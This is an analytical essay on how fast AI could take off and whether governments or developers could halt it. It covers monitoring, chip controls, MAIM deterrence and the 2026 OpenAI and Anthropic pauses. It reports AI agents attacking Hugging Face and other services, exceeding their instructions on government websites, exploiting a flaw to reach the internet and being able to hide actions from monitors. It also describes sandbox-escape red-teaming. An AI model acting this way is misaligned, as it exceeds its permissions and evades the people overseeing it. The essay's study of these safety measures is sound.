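Speed makes all four more likely because it leaves less time to notice, agree and act, but it doesn't guarantee any of them. They also need different remedies. Better monitoring won't change the mind of a government that wants to win a race, and a treaty won't recover an AI that has already copied itself onto stolen machines.

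Developers have sometimes noticed trouble late. OpenAI admitted in its report on the Hugging Face attack that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It has since extended its monitoring, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

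Safeguards on AI agents aren't foolproof. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

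This kind of monitoring is also meant to catch agents that misbehave, so it wouldn't detect a takeoff in which every agent followed its instructions and the research just went faster. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was progressing, and its estimate still had a wide margin of error.

### How much a delay matters

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic gave in *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began. In nine days, task length would grow by about 5 per cent. In two years, it would double six times, to 64 times its original length. The table also shows the growth over the same delays if progress were ten times as fast, with task length doubling about every 12 days.

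| Delay | Growth in task length at the present pace | Growth at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1.05 times | 1.67 times |
| 6 weeks | 1.27 times | 11 times |
| 90 days | 1.67 times | 170 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | The trend would break down first |

At the present pace of AI progress, a company that takes nine days to react loses very little, but a legislature that takes two years to pass a law will be regulating very different systems from those it debated. If progress were ten times faster, a nine-day delay would matter as much as a 90-day delay does now. Governments and companies would therefore need to agree on rules before a fast takeoff began, and give someone the authority to act on them immediately.

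An AI's ability to resist a government doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. If an AI can now complete tasks that take an expert 16 hours, six doublings would bring it to 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. After that 64-fold increase, it might be no better at resisting than before, if officials could still cut off its electricity, or it might have gone from failing at every escape plan to succeeding at one.

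### Would someone else always continue?

In a 1993 passage that Noahpinion quotes, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that if the "technological Singularity" "can happen, it will". He meant the point at which machines become much more intelligent than people. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger, because each advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else makes it first.

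Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, reached the slightly milder conclusion in 2026 that sufficiently frightened governments could slow AI down but could never halt it completely. If an intelligence explosion starts once AI reaches some threshold of ability, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Smith also expects AI safety research to fall behind as soon as the explosion starts, so he doubts that the extra years would make the explosion safe.

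He is right that AI will reach the threshold if the threshold exists and progress never stops. But the value of a delay depends on how people use it. Two to five years would be enough to train operators, build manual backups and improve the security of AI companies, all of which would make a later halt easier. Political attitudes could also change in that time, especially after a serious accident.

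Smith also assumes that the explosion can't be interrupted once it has begun. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, progress takes about 17 months to become ten times as fast. Developers could stop during those months if they noticed the acceleration and wanted to.

States have restrained some dangerous technologies for a long time. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Treaties, alliances, uranium controls and pressure from the superpowers helped. Hendrycks and colleagues also point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own defences against missiles. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

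The Biological Weapons Convention, signed the same year, is a less encouraging case. It included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge weapons programme. Satellites could detect missile defences under construction but not what was growing inside a laboratory.

These cases are evidence against Vinge's claim that a ban only lets someone else win, but they are weaker evidence that governments could halt AI. The superpowers already had nuclear weapons when they began to restrain other countries. Giving up advanced AI would also mean losing a product that people use every day, whereas a country loses no income when it gives up a warhead.

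AI is easier to restrain than most software because few places make the chips it needs. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with uranium and suggest that governments monitor shipments, track inventories and require chips to report their location. A few governments acting together could probably prevent anyone else from building a huge new AI data centre, but they would find it harder to locate all the chips already sold.

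Better software would also weaken a limit on chips. If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues start from, a project would need only about a fortieth as many chips after two years. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly without large experiments, but governments would still have to keep lowering the limit. Chip controls could therefore support a pause of some years, but probably couldn't sustain a permanent ban on their own.

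### Whether the leader would become unbeatable

A halt would also be harder if one project got so far ahead that nobody could force it to stop. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff would probably give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. He compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. With a three-week takeoff, a leader six months ahead would finish before the runner-up began. But if the takeoff lasted ten years, both projects would go through most of it at the same time, and neither would be likely to dominate.

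The same head start gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. By the table's figures, a 90-day lead means the leader's AI can do tasks 1.67 times as long as the follower's AI can at the present pace. At ten times that pace, it could do tasks 170 times as long.

Short leads and rapid copying could keep this gap much smaller. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to his policies. If a rival could copy each advance within a week, the gap would be only about 1.5 times even if progress were ten times as fast.

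Rivals can copy a model more easily when its developer releases it. By late November, some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were better at mathematics, science and AI research than any model on the market, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which cites employees interviewed by Axios. A rival can't study a model it has never used, so it would have to steal the model or discover the same methods independently, and it would need enough chips to run it.

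The leading project could still stop even if it had a decisive advantage over its rivals. Its staff could refuse to continue, or its government could close it, provided they still controlled the AI. But winning might look too valuable to give up. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments in such a race might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept only a three in a million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

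### Threatening to sabotage rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state is in danger whether its rival loses control of a superintelligence or keeps it, so the state will attack the project before it succeeds, and the rival, knowing this, won't try to build one.

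An attack could take several forms, which they arrange from least to most aggressive:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage its training data, its models or its chips.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens other targets, and the conflict becomes a wider war.

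They think AI projects are very vulnerable to the milder forms. Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which makes secret sabotage hard to recognise. Data centres above ground are easy to hit, and burying them would make construction take three to five times as long. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences, and to build them far from cities. Inspections would help states avoid attacking ordinary commercial services, and could be done by AI systems that report only whether a project is breaking the rules.

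They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped. Because their plan relies on the threat of force instead of trust, it could work between governments that dislike each other, and it gives a state that has fallen behind a way to stop the state in the lead.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz doubts that a threat to attack a rival's superintelligence project would be convincing enough. Each side has to believe that superintelligence is close, that its rival also believes this, and that the rival would risk a war over it. States have rarely launched preventive attacks, even when the danger was clearer. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A government might also persuade itself that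 the rival's project wasn't so dangerous, since superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb.

He also thinks sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and he isn't confident it would do even that. Projects keep backups, and they could use AI to check for errors and defend their networks. If a project is nine months ahead and an attack delays it by three, it is still six months ahead. The attacker would have to keep attacking, with a risk of war each time.

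MAIM would also work less well the faster AI progressed. If a takeoff ran on existing data centres, satellite images would show nothing new, and a rival might need months to work out what was happening. Threats are more useful against a project that has to build enormous new facilities first. Even then, they could encourage secrecy and make an accidental war more likely, so MAIM seems a dangerous substitute for an agreement that both sides could check, though it could help to enforce one.

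### What happened when developers paused

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work. These pauses are the best available evidence of how a stop works in practice.

| Pause | Reason | What stopped | Length | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the coming Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests continued |
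| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller internal research continued |

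OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into four services besides Hugging Face. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI also stopped its leading models from running code or using tools that might have internet access in its research systems. It then decided case by case which jobs could restart. Many were still on hold in mid-August, as was its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

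OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error on the 20th. Early reports, including Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, instead linked it to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, because the company had disclosed those incidents hours before announcing the pause. The article also reported that OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

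During this pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted research systems. Some of them reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its models now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI found and repaired serious weaknesses in eleven days, but a more capable model might still find others.

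Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, had a different purpose. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, so in early December nobody outside the company could know how long the delay would last.

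Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped releasing models altogether. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month (Actualno, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, 2026) before suspending general releases of new frontier models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The pauses show that developers can stop their own training, even with billions of dollars at stake. They also weaken the claim that companies will never give up any speed for safety. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and none had to let a competitor take a lasting lead. Google's releases suggest that rivals may continue when others slow down. A halt that lasted for years, or that covered all the leading companies, would be a much harder test.

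### Stopping before there is something to steal

Christiano wants developers to slow down before they build a superintelligence. He puts the risk of losing control of AI within a year at well above 10 per cent unless developers take precautions that slow them significantly. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano thinks they should pause work on better AI methods until their security and alignment are good enough to continue.

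A pause would be harder to maintain after a dangerous model had been trained, because the model could be stolen. Suppose a developer locks away a finished model, and thieves have a 5 per cent chance of stealing it each month. The chance of a theft is then 46 per cent within a year and 71 per cent within two. If the developer stops before training the model, thieves can still take the developer's research methods, but they have to train the model themselves.

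A theft could also end the pause, because the developer would be under great pressure to resume once a competitor had the same model and perhaps less interest in safety. Mowshowitz thinks a stolen model is a bigger danger than a rival catching up while the leading US companies pause. He believes a model kept inside one company has at least some chance of staying secret, especially if it helps with its own security.

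The main drawback of pausing early is that others may not pause too. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind and continue at full speed, a two-year American pause could give them the lead. A shorter pause would reduce this risk, and a company could use it to improve the security that a longer one would require. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, proposes stopping the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiating with China to make the halt international, according to Common Dreams. An international halt would deal with rivals better than a pause by one country, but it depends on each government being able to check that the other has stopped.

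### The dispute over pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI development should slow down because AI abilities were advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He rejected a complete halt as impractical and undesirable, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first.

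His second essay, in November, proposed principles for a US law, listed in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Officials or licensed auditors would test the models, and regulators could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to Aguirre's approach of capping computing power, but didn't propose specific thresholds.

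The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The company could use the model for safety work immediately, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a reactor, because it would slow the feedback from one generation of AI to the next and give people time to study each model. It would also set a minimum time between generations, which Ord's argument implies would keep progress finite.

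Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which it describes as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly short. He imagines that once full self-improvement begins, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop the car but only slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

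Others at the leading companies would prefer to limit how capable models become. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that one measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the prediction error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and he thinks new abilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. Because companies use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing this score, he recommends combining several measures. No company had agreed to a ceiling when he made the proposal.

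Some critics worry more about the regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could stop a model. He also expects the rules to favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Both are reasonable concerns about how to write a law, but they are weaker reasons to reject one because existing companies already have so much power over what they build and when they stop.

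In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to set a good example. The example may encourage other companies to take more care, but Anthropic's progress also encourages them to go faster. An enforceable law would weaken that pressure by also slowing the competitors subject to it.

Several powerful people oppose a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry didn't need one, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that developers use to train AI. In June 2025, before Amodei made these proposals, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that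 the way to make AI safe was to develop it in the open. President Trump promised never to hold the technology back (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026).

Zuckerberg's position allows for individual delays, and Meta's own delay is evidence that companies sometimes choose them. But these delays don't help if a company that sees no danger continues while the others wait. Huang's point about openness has some merit, since outsiders can find faults that a developer misses. However, nobody can recall published weights, so openness also makes a later stop harder.

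Trump's opposition is the main obstacle to any US law. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further than Amodei's proposal. It would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but if Trump vetoed either proposal, they would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.
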